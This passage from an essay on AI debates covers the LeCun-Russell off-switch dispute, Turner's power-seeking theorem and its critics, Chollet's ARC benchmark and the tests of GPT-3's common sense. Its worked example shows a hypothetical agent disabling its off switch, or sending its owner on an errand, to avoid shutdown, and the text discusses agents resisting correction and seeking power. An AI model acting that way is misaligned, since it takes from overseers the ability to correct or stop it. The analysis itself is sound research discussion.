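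LeCun cited his own employer, Facebook, to show that people do correct bad objectives. It had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and about two years earlier it had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both were right that Facebook chose a bad objective, and that it later changed it. But Facebook's software could not resist the change, so the episode is little evidence about how a machine able to resist correction would behave.

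LeCun also argued that the discussion was premature. Developers trained the AI systems of the time in advance, and the systems then carried out their tasks without further regard to the objective, so they could not invent a dangerous new strategy. Until there was a visible path towards an autonomous intelligent machine, he wrote, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) opened with that remark. Russell replied that nobody needs to know how a future system will work to see the problem. A system that maximises a fixed objective that leaves something out will do more damage as it becomes more capable.

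Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, took a middle position. He thought the dispute depended on whether people could solve the problem of giving machines the right values. He was not sure they could, but it seemed reasonable to him to think they would. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell might not, because the remaining 0.1% could be an existential catastrophe.

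Bengio agreed with LeCun that designers have much more control over a machine's objective than society has over a person's. But he agreed with Russell that more powerful agents find it easier to exploit gaps in their objectives and do more damage when they do, which leaves little time for corrections. He also worried that people would unleash dangerous AI out of greed or stupidity, which would not require a superintelligent machine. In 2019 he concluded that researchers should start work on the problem early, a much milder position than the one he took in 2023.

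### A worked example

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for completing its task and 0 otherwise. If it leaves its off switch alone, then in 100 attempts its owner switches it off 9 times and it breaks down once, so its expected reward is 0.90. If it disables the switch, only the breakdown remains, and its expected reward is 0.99. An agent that only maximizes its expected reward therefore disables the switch. It would do the same if the difference were a thousandth as large, which is why Russell could write "however small".

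LeCun's remedy is a penalty. If disabling the switch costs the agent an amount *c*, it leaves the switch alone whenever:

$$0.99 - c < 0.90, \quad \text{that is, } c > 0.09$$

A penalty of 0.5 is more than enough. This supports LeCun, because a single extra term in the objective has changed the agent's choice. But suppose the agent can also send its owner on a long errand, which usually leaves nobody near the switch and raises the agent's chance of success to 0.97. The designers never thought of errands and set no penalty for them, so the agent sends the owner away, because 0.97 exceeds both 0.90 and 0.49. Richard Mallah, another participant in the exchange, had objected that designers cannot list every such exception in advance.

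Russell preferred to make the agent uncertain about its objective. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance, whenever the owner reaches for the switch, that completing the task would do harm ten times as bad as success is good. In the 9 attempts out of 100 where the owner would have switched it off, completing the task is then worth, on average:

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-10) = -1.2$$

If the other 90 completed attempts are all harmless, disabling the switch is worth 0.90 − 0.09 × 1.2 = 0.792.

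| What the agent maximises | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion of the task | 0.90 | 0.99 | Disable |
| Completion, with a penalty of 0.5 for disabling | 0.90 | 0.49 | Leave alone |
| What the owner wants, about which it is uncertain | 0.90 | 0.792 | Leave alone |

The uncertain agent does not send its owner on errands either. An errand prevents 7 of the 9 interruptions, so its value is 0.90 − 0.07 × 1.2 = 0.816, and the agent works this out without anyone having forbidden errands. But this protection depends on the agent's doubt. If its estimate of how often its owner is right to intervene falls from 20% to below one in eleven, it disables the switch again.

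The example also exposes a difficulty with LeCun's plan to correct objectives as problems appear. A machine that pursues only its current goal has reason to resist being given a new one, much as it has reason to resist being switched off, because either change makes the current goal less likely to be achieved. The engineers must therefore get the machine's willingness to accept corrections right at the start.

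### What the theorem on power proves

The coffee robot example covers one objective in one imaginary world. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2019), examined what happens with most objectives. The paper cited LeCun, Zador and Pinker for the possibility that fear of power-seeking comes from treating machines like people, and set out to test that possibility with mathematics.

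Turner and colleagues model an agent in a world with a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a plan that collects as much reward as possible. They take a reward function, shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each choice.

Suppose an agent can stay forever in any of three states: off, room A or room B. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these states in six ways. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward goes to the state with the 3. Off has the 3 in two of the six assignments, so in the other four the agent avoids being switched off. With 1,000 such states, off would be best in only one of every 1,000 assignments. In the video game Pac-Man, a ghost that catches the player ends the game for good, while a living player can still reach thousands of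 other final states. Most ways of scoring the game, including absurd ones, therefore make it best to avoid immediate death.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

*V\** is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* under the reward function *R*, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Subtracting *R(s)* removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit. 𝔼 averages over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2. A state that lets the agent choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages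 2/3. Having more options gives the agent more power, and the theorem shows that under certain symmetries in the environment, most reward functions favour actions that keep more options open.

This is a sound reply to the claim that only an evolved instinct could make a machine avoid shutdown. The structure of the world gives the agent a reason to avoid it, because an agent that is off can reach no other state. But the theorem covers only perfectly optimal agents in simplified worlds, and it gives equal weight to every shuffle of a reward function, while designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledged both limits. They conjectured that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand when or why power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

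### Objections from philosophers

In *Instrumental divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow (2024) used decision theory to analyse an imagined superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. He found that rationality alone would make such an agent somewhat more likely to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep its options open. These tendencies fall well short of a takeover. He argued that disempowering humanity might even close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. A preference for keeping options open also doesn't mean making them as secure as possible. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, disputes the finding about desires, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, a machine might resist LeCun's corrections less than the worked example implies.

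David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raised five challenges to the theorems, and his *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) developed the critique further. He points out that people often move from the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals to the claim that the agent will pursue power, and then that it will pursue enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. This is a better version of LeCun's point about safeguards. An agent with several goals does not sacrifice all the others for a gain in one, though designers still have to make sure it has those other goals.

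Thorstad also changed Turner's world by replacing the single off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that he called Dreamland. An agent that enters can move freely between these states but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the three-state example, dividing "off" into ten separate harmless states cuts the share of shuffles that favour staying on from two thirds to one sixth. If such counts predict behaviour, engineers can make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that all ten states amount to being off, counting states predicts very little and gives no reason to expect that agents will avoid shutdown.

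This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it does not affect the coffee robot, whose reason to press the button comes from its own goal and involves no counting of other goals. Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent could not easily have had the shuffled values. He puts the value of helping an old lady across the street at 1 and of robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible acts multiplies the shuffles that would make him a criminal, but it does not make him any more likely to become one. An agent's likely values depend on how it acquires them, which Turner's model leaves out.

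Thorstad expects training to do this well enough. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The model could identify what people would object to, which counts against Pinker's caricature of a brilliant machine that misunderstands instructions. Its answer is weaker evidence of what an agent with real tools would do, which experimenters began to test directly in 2024.

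In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner, writing online as TurnTrout, complained that nobody on either side of the 2019 exchange had realised they should be debating how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a machine learns to seek it. In a later post, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he maintained that there was no good evidence that future language models would become an existential risk without anyone prompting them towards a large task. He worried more about people turning the models into agents and instructing them to carry out large-scale projects.

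## 2019 to 2020: Chollet's definition of intelligence and the ARC test

In November 2019, a month after LeCun and Russell argued about what a highly intelligent machine would want, François Chollet took up the question of how to tell whether a machine is intelligent. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposed a definition and a set of puzzles to go with it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Chollet meant the puzzles to be easy for people, and he knew of no machine-learning method that could handle them.

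### Why skill does not measure intelligence

Researchers usually judge an AI program by how well it performs a particular task, and for decades the favourite task was chess. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell hoped that work on chess programs would lead to progress on much broader abilities. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess.

Chollet argued that developers can produce skill at any fixed task in two ways. They can write knowledge into the program, as Deep Blue's engineers did with the judgment of chess masters, or they can supply so much training data that the program can handle nearly every situation by looking up the closest match. A high score then reflects how much the developers knew or how much data they had.

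One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, non-champions found within days how to beat it reliably. They had practiced far less than the program, but they could adapt to new situations.

Chollet wanted to measure generalization, the ability to handle situations unlike earlier ones. In his July 2017 essay *The Limitations of Deep Learning*, he wrote that neural networks were capable only of local generalization, to situations very close to their past data. People could adapt quickly to radically new situations, which he called extreme generalization. In 2019 he placed broad generalization between the two. A household robot would have it if it could walk into any kitchen and make a cup of coffee. He also wanted a test's problems to be new to the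 developers as well as to the program, because a developer who knows the problems in advance can prepare the answers.

### The definition and the formula

Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. If two beginners each play fifty games of chess, the one who ends up better has learned more efficiently. The comparison would be unfair if one had already spent ten years playing a similar game.

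His formula, without some of its labels, is:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

- *I* is the system's intelligence over a chosen set of tasks, the scope, and *T* is one of those tasks.
- *θ*<sub>T</sub> is the level of skill the system must reach on the task, and *ω*<sub>T</sub> is the weight the evaluator gives to skill at that task.
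- *C* is a curriculum, a course of training that gets the system to that level, and *P*<sub>C</sub> is the probability of that curriculum.
- *GD* is generalization difficulty, the share of a good solution that the training examples leave unexplained.
- *P*<sub>T</sub> is the system's priors, the share of the solution it contains before training.
- *E* is experience, the amount of relevant information that training gives the system and that it did not already have.

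The formula multiplies the skill a system reaches on each task by how hard the generalization was, divides by priors plus experience, and averages the results over the tasks. Chollet measured generalization difficulty (*GD*), priors and experience against the length of the shortest computer program that does the task well enough. If *GD* is 0.5, someone who has the shortest program that handles the training examples still lacks half of the program needed for the task.

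Suppose systems A and B both reach the required skill on such a task, with the weight and the skill level both set to 1, and each starts with 0.2 of the solution built in. A learns everything the first time, so its experience is 0.8 and it scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. B keeps forgetting things and relearning them, so its experience adds up to 3.8 and it scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 3.8) = 0.125. By this measure A is four times as intelligent as B, even though they are equally skilled.

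A system can gain skill from built-in knowledge or extensive training data, but both lower its score. Built-in knowledge increases *P*<sub>T</sub>, and training data that cover almost every situation bring *GD* close to zero, because the examples already contain the solution.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no general method finds the shortest program for a task. The formula is more useful as advice to test designers, who should state what knowledge the test assumes, limit training, and choose problems that nobody could have prepared for.

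### How ARC works

Each ARC task begins with a few pairs of grids, typically three. A pair consists of an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule, specific to that task, produces from it. The solver then receives a new input grid, or occasionally two or three, and has to produce the output grid for each, including its size. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

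Here is a simple invented task whose rule comes from one of Chollet's examples, in which a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. R stands for red, B for blue and a dot for black.

```
Example 1
. . . . . .        . . . . . .
R . . . B .   →    . . . R B .
. . . . . .        . . . . . .
```

Example 2
. B .              . B .
. . .         →    . R .
. . .              . . .
. R .              . . .

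Test
. . . . R .
B . . . R .   →    ?
. . . . . .
```

After the first example, the rule could be that red moves three cells to the right. In the second example red moves two cells up, so no fixed move fits both. Moving towards blue until the two touch does. In the test, red covers two cells, which neither example prepared the solver for. A person sees a single bar and slides the whole bar to the left:

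```
. R . . . .
B R . . . .
. . . . . .
```

A program that treats each cell separately would have no reason to move the upper red cell, because its row contains nothing blue.

Treating the bar as one object is part of what Chollet called Core Knowledge, a term from developmental psychology for what people know from birth or learn very early. ARC assumes four kinds:

- Objects hold together, persist when something partly hides them, and affect each other by contact.
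- Some changes make sense as the pursuit of a goal.
- People can count, compare and sort small numbers of things.
- Shapes can be symmetrical, rotated, enlarged, or inside one another.

The ARC tasks require no language and no facts about the world, which fits Chollet's view of language. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, he described language as a layer on top of cognition and suggested that babies probably think in movements and actions before they think in words.

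The original collection had 1,000 tasks. Chollet published 400 easier ones for training and 400 harder ones for evaluation, and kept 200 hidden. A solver had three attempts at each test grid and learned only whether an attempt was right. One wrong cell made the whole answer wrong, and the score was the percentage of tasks solved. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers later cut the attempts to two and divided the hidden tasks into two sets of 100, one for programs that run without internet access and one for commercial models that run on their owners' computers.

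The claim that people find ARC easy has decent support. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the original hidden tasks, and together they solved every one. In a New York University study, ten crowd workers attempted each public evaluation task, and for 99% of the tasks at least one of the ten succeeded. That is a much easier standard than one person solving every task.

### The 2020 competition and GPT-3

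Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, announced a contest on ARC in February 2020, with $20,000 in prizes and a test of 100 hidden tasks. A week later, Lange (2020) wrote in *On “On the Measure of Intelligence” by F. Chollet (2019)* that Chollet's paper offered a definition of intelligence that researchers could use to measure progress towards a shared goal.

The winner, who used the name icecuber, solved about 20% of them by searching over small programs. He wrote 142 elementary operations on grids by hand. His program tried chains of these operations on the example inputs, kept those that turned every input into its output, and ran them on the test grid. If "slide one object until it touches another" were among the operations, the invented task above would take one step.

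The weakness of this method is that the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length. With 142 operations there are about 20,000 chains of two steps and about 400 million of four, so the search soon becomes impractical for tasks that need long chains. Chollet had suggested in 2019 that a program search might solve ARC if a neural network guided it towards promising programs, but icecuber's search had no such guide.

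No entry based on neural networks alone scored above 1%. According to Chollet and colleagues, GPT-3 scored 0% on the public evaluation tasks when testers typed in the examples and asked for the answer. GPT-3 could use the made-up word "farduddle" correctly after reading one definition, so its failure here supports Chollet's view that a model can be very skilled with text and still be unable to work out an unfamiliar rule. But the score alone doesn't show why it failed, because a model that found the rule and misplaced one cell would also get no credit.

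Chollet said that ARC scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, before OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% in December 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024).

### From the 2017 essay to a test

The paper builds on two claims from Chollet's 2017 essay. The first is that intelligence depends on its situation, so the paper's formula measures it only over a chosen scope of tasks. The second is that human intelligence is specialised. ARC therefore assumes knowledge that humans share, so an octopus might do badly on it without being stupid.

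Chollet's essay gave readers no way to prove him wrong about machines, because he could call any impressive new program specialised. By publishing ARC, he committed himself in advance to a test. If a machine solved the hidden tasks as well as people do, without unlimited data or answers its developers had written in, he would have to accept that it had something he thought the AI of 2019 lacked. Few of the other skeptics had offered a test that precise.

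The test bears mainly on the timeline question, however. A high score would be little evidence against Chollet's argument that bottlenecks keep self-improvement slow.

His definition also differs from Bostrom's, which concerns performance. A machine that outdid people in practically every field because its developers had given it enough built-in knowledge or training data would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Chollet's formula could still give it a low score, which would do little to reassure anyone worried about what the machine might do.

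### Criticisms and Chollet's answers

Some readers doubted that the definition was needed. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), a blog post, questions whether an AI needs human-like priors, or whether the human mind works with priors at all. The blogger did not much mind how people define intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, praises the definition but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency. Chollet can concede this, since he needs only a quantity worth measuring. He included human priors because comparing a person with a machine is fair only if both start with similar knowledge.

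The choice of coloured grids is more open to question. People see an ARC task as a picture, while a language model receives the rows as text, one after another. In the invented task, the two red cells touch on the page but are six places apart in the text. GPT-3's score of zero may therefore reflect trouble with the layout as well as with the reasoning. Chollet answered that he had stated the assumed knowledge openly and provided 400 training tasks that show it, so developers could build it in. That is a good answer for programs designed for ARC, but GPT-3 was not designed for it. Chollet and colleagues report that effective language-model entries in 2024 were often specially designed to handle two-dimensional grids, so the layout probably accounts for some of the difficulty.

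Chollet defined intelligence as a ratio, but an ARC score is just the percentage of tasks solved. icecuber supplied 142 operations as priors, and his 20% score did not account for them, though the contest rules did limit computing power. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded to run later contests, says that brute-force search demonstrates skill and not intelligence. By that reasoning, the winning score in 2020 was weak evidence of intelligence.

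*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, supports Chollet's emphasis on efficiency by noting that systems with similar ARC scores can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. The score alone therefore leaves out something important. But the survey compares costs, while Chollet's formula counts information and ignores computing power. He mentioned efficiency in computing, time and energy only as possible additions.

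Kaggle's ranking method was also flawed. Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* points out that the public ranking used all 100 hidden tasks. Contestants never saw the tasks, but they could keep whichever changes raised their score, and no separate set remained to check whether the gains were real. The same article says the organisers had been confident that nobody would solve more than 20 tasks, but the winner solved 21.

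A correct grid may also be weaker evidence than it seems. In the invented task, a program could use either the simpler general rule or the rule "red moves up or left until it touches blue, or right if there is no other way" and answer correctly. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a solver that produces the right grid has acquired a rule it can reuse in closely related cases.

Passing ARC might not show general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstraction puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class. Chollet had admitted in 2019 that nobody had established what an ARC score predicts. Among other weaknesses, he noted that he had not measured how hard it was to generalize from the training tasks to the evaluation tasks, and that 1,000 tasks might not be varied enough.

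Chollet suggested that a program that matched humans on ARC could learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations. His evidence was that people's scores on intelligence tests, which ARC resembles, predict how well they do at other mental tasks. This is weak support, because the people who take those tests all have similar brains. A machine built differently might solve the puzzles without having the other abilities.

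Chollet called his expectations for ARC "highly speculative" and wrote that they might prove as wrong as Newell's hopes for chess, especially if the tasks turned out to have shortcuts that needed no intelligence. Many of the tasks did have such shortcuts. Most of the 2020 entries were built on brute-force search, and when the organisers combined all the entries, they solved 49% of the hidden tasks.

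## 2020 to 2022: GPT-3 and the dispute over scaling

GPT-3 appeared in the same spring as the first ARC contest. It scored zero on Chollet's puzzles but wrote fluent essays and working computer code, and the skeptics had to account for these abilities. Gwern, a pseudonymous supporter of scaling, argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that neural networks gain new abilities as developers give them more data and computing power. Even he was surprised that GPT-3, more than ten times larger than any earlier network, had not run into diminishing returns. If he was right, reaching AGI might depend more on money than on new ideas.

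### Etzioni on overrated mechanisms

In October 2020, Oren Etzioni discussed GPT-3 with John Etchemendy, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which published the transcript as *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020). Etzioni said that throughout his thirty years in the field, there had always been some mechanism that raised inflated hopes. In the 1950s it was the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems from a famous treatise on logic. Later it was expert systems, which apply rules that specialists write down. Each did something remarkable, but neither led to human-level intelligence.

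He thought GPT-3 was the latest of these. It only calculated which word was likely to come next, and he took the simplicity of that procedure as a warning. He said it could not understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. He still thought AGI was decades or even centuries away, unless the early signs he called canaries began to appear.

The history he cited is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 would stall too. Etchemendy, who had worked on theorem proving, recalled that it stalled because the difficulty of the problems exploded. In 2020, nobody had found a comparable limit for language models. A simple procedure can also produce complicated results, as natural selection does. Etzioni allowed for this possibility when he said that a Boeing 747 flies without resembling a bird, so machines might reach intelligence by a different route.

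Etchemendy argued that GPT-3 must be on the wrong track because it had processed 57 billion times as many words as a person does in a lifetime. He had mistaken 570 gigabytes of training text for 570 billion megabytes. The true ratio is a few hundred at most, which is still large, and Etzioni agreed that people learn far more from far less. Etzioni's example, that children can use a word after hearing it once, was weaker because GPT-3 had done something similar with the made-up word "farduddle".

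### The Marcus and Davis tests

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, looked for evidence that GPT-3 did not understand what it wrote. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their questions in August 2020. Most of the questions were unfinished stories for GPT-3 to continue. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published some of the worst results:

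- A thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead."
- A dining table is too wide for a doorway. GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half.
- A lawyer finds that his suit is stained but his bathing suit is clean. GPT-3 sent him to court in the bathing suit.

Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned how words relate to one another but nothing about the world. In their view, it wrote that the drinker had died because similar phrases often follow sentences about someone who cannot smell a drink but swallows it anyway.

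Marcus and Davis (2020) released the complete list of 157 tests, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, alongside the article. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and warned that these numbers were "essentially meaningless". They had written the questions to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those that the game answered sensibly. The list therefore shows that GPT-3 made such mistakes but not how often it made them.

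GPT-3's answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. When Marcus and Davis introduced the grape juice story as a quiz about which mixtures are dangerous, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar trick. When GPT-3 played Stephen Hawking in a conversation, it gave good answers to questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2. Enthusiasts took such results as proof that GPT-3 had the knowledge and needed only a better prompt. Marcus and Davis replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. Both sides had a point, since GPT-3 could answer such questions but not reliably.

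### Which blunders disappeared

By 2022 OpenAI had released improved versions of GPT-3, and some of its well-known mistakes had disappeared. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?*, a blog post from March 2022, asked why. GPT-3 had once answered one question with nonsense about North Korea and the price of corn. It now gave the same sensible answer every time, which might mean that somebody had corrected it by hand.

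In June Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tested this in *My Bet*. He gave the newer GPT-3 nine questions that GPT-2 had failed, along with similar questions of his own, and found no sign of corrections by hand. GPT-3 got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly he marked them. It also scored 4.5 out of 6 on the questions that the 2020 model had failed. He predicted that larger models would keep fixing such errors, because each failure Marcus cited had lasted only a year or two. Alexander was extrapolating from the record of refuted critics, much as Etzioni had from the record of disappointed enthusiasts.

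Within days, Davis and Marcus tested the new version on 80 examples and found only a slight improvement under strict marking (*Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, 2022). They pointed out that Alexander could not have detected any decline, because he had retested only questions that GPT-3 had previously failed. In one question, six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 correctly answered in 2020 that there were seven, but in 2022 it answered five.

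This objection matters because GPT-3's answers varied from one run to the next. If a model gets each question right half the time and never improves, somebody who retests only its failures will still see it answer about half of them correctly. At that rate, chance alone could explain three of Alexander's 4.5 points. But Marcus and Davis had also selected their 2020 questions for failure, so chance may account for some of the improvement they found as well.

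GPT-4 removed most of this doubt about the old questions. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a LessWrong post, reports that GPT-4 answered all 15 of Alexander's questions correctly. A model with a 50% chance of getting each question right would do that about once in 33,000 attempts. Some readers suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on the published questions, but one reader rephrased a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well.

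| Test | Model | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Davis, August 2020 | GPT-3 | 157, chosen to be hard | 71 right, 70 wrong, 16 flawed |
| Alexander, June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 9 that GPT-2 failed | 5 to 7 right |
| Alexander, June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 6 that GPT-3 failed | 4.5 points |
| Davis and Marcus, June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 80 from the original list | 40 right, 32 wrong, 8 flawed |
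| *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, 2023 | GPT-4 | The 15 Alexander had used | 15 right |

Marcus had instead predicted that new failures would replace the old ones. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander quotes Marcus's offer to bet that he and Davis would find many errors in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Marcus complained in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that Alexander had attributed to him the claim that the failures "prove" statistical AI is a dead end.

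People soon found new errors. When asked for the third letter of the third word in the question itself, GPT-4 identified the third word as "third", although it was "the". One reader of the LessWrong post noticed that GPT-4 could reason aloud towards an answer but often failed when it had to abandon its first approach. Reasoning models later got better at changing approach.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the whole list on the models of 2025 or 2026, but other tests show that models remained unreliable after they stopped making the grape juice mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 gave false answers to 33% of a set of questions about public figures, about twice the rate of o1. That June researchers at Apple found that reasoning models could solve a disk-moving puzzle with a few disks but failed as the number grew, though critics blamed part of the failure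 on limits on answer length. In June 2026 Stanford HAI reported on a test in which two AI models working together on code did worse than one alone. These tasks are harder than deciding whether grape juice is poisonous, so Alexander was right that specific blunders would disappear, and Marcus was right that models would still fail in ways users could not easily predict.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

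Melanie Mitchell was less concerned with what GPT-3 got wrong than with why people keep expecting human-level AI too soon. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, blamed four mistaken assumptions, three of which also appear in the summary of her talk in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report:

- **Narrow AI lies on a continuum with general AI.** People treat success in one domain as a step towards success in all of them. The excitement over the Logic Theorist rested on this assumption.
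- **What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines.** Computers beat grandmasters at chess, yet young children beat computers at common sense.
- **The words researchers use for a program describe what it does.** If they say that a program "reads" a text, they may come to believe that it reads as a person does. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had called such terms "wishful mnemonics" in 1976.
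- **Intelligence is all in the brain.** Mitchell argued that human thought depends on the body as well, so a disembodied program may lack something essential.

GPT-3 fits the warning about words well, since "understand" is a wishful word for predicting text. But "cutting and pasting", Marcus and Davis's phrase for what GPT-3 does, is a loose metaphor that can also mislead readers, in the other direction. GPT-3 is a harder case for the claim about narrow AI, because developers trained it only to predict text, and it turned out to translate, answer questions and write code.

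Misjudging which tasks are hard for machines can make people too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. In April 2021, Mitchell listed self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as long-promised technologies that had proved harder than expected, which was true at the time. Nineteen months later, ChatGPT made conversation with a computer an everyday activity, while housekeeping robots remained much further behind.

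### LeCun's alternative to scaling

Yann LeCun thought scaling would help but would not be enough. *Human Level AI* (2022) reproduces a statement from that May in which he again rejected the term AGI. He wrote that the field was making some progress towards human-level AI but still lacked some fundamental concepts, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to get there because nobody knew how many concepts were missing.

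In June LeCun proposed some of the missing concepts in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The abstract, which Benzon posted in *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, begins with the question of how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals. LeCun's answer was that a machine should learn a world model, largely by watching. This internal simulator would predict the next state of the machine's surroundings, rather than the next word as a language model does, and the machine would use the predictions to choose what to do.

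Planning would work roughly as follows. The machine summarises its situation as a state *s*. For each possible action *a*, the world model predicts the state that would follow. Another part of the machine, the cost module, assigns each state a number *C* that is high for bad outcomes. The machine then looks for the series of actions with the lowest total cost:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = \text{Pred}(s_t, a_t)$$

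In this way, a robot carrying a full cup could work out that a sharp turn would spill the coffee, without spilling any. LeCun wanted every part to be differentiable, so that the machine could calculate how a small change in any action would change the cost, and use that to improve its plan step by step.

The most original part was how the world model learns. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) turns the present and future scenes into summaries and learns to predict one summary from the other. The summaries can leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf in the background of a video, so the model doesn't use computation trying to predict them. A stack of such models would plan at several levels, with one handling "get to the airport" and another handling each step towards the taxi.

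LeCun's paper proposed a design without a working system to test it, so it gave no evidence that scaling would fail. In ZDNET's *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, LeCun compared this to explaining the basic principles of rockets without the details of how to build one. Marcus (2022), in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, complained that LeCun was repeating criticisms Marcus had published in 2018, which LeCun had then called "mostly wrong". They still disagreed about the remedy, because Marcus wanted programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

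In his 2019 argument with Stuart Russell, LeCun had called the discussion premature because there was no visible path to an autonomous machine. He had now published what he considered such a path, and the machine it described would plan ahead to minimise a cost, much like Russell's coffee robot. LeCun's safeguard was to keep the basic costs fixed, so that training could not change them. This stops the machine's goals from drifting, but it does not answer Russell's worry about an objective that leaves something out.

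### Pinker and Aaronson on whether intelligence is a quantity

The blunders also set off an email discussion that included Steven Pinker, Scott Aaronson, Marcus, Davis, Alexander and Douglas Hofstadter, who said he was terrified of what such systems would become. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, June 2022) contains an essay by Pinker, Aaronson's response and Pinker's reply.

Pinker first separated two questions. Cognitive scientists want to know whether people use language as GPT-3 does, and he thought they don't. He wrote that GPT-3 had needed half a trillion words, while children become quite good at language in three years and need other people to learn it. Engineers want to know whether larger models will lead to AGI, a question Pinker thought made little sense. He still considered AGI a fantasy, and he thought most definitions that avoided magical powers, such as "smarter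 than humans in every way", were circular.

Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. By this definition, a basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose. Pinker inferred that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will produce "just better and better gadgets" and no superintelligence. The inference fails for the same reason as Kelly's, since one system can be better than another at achieving many goals.

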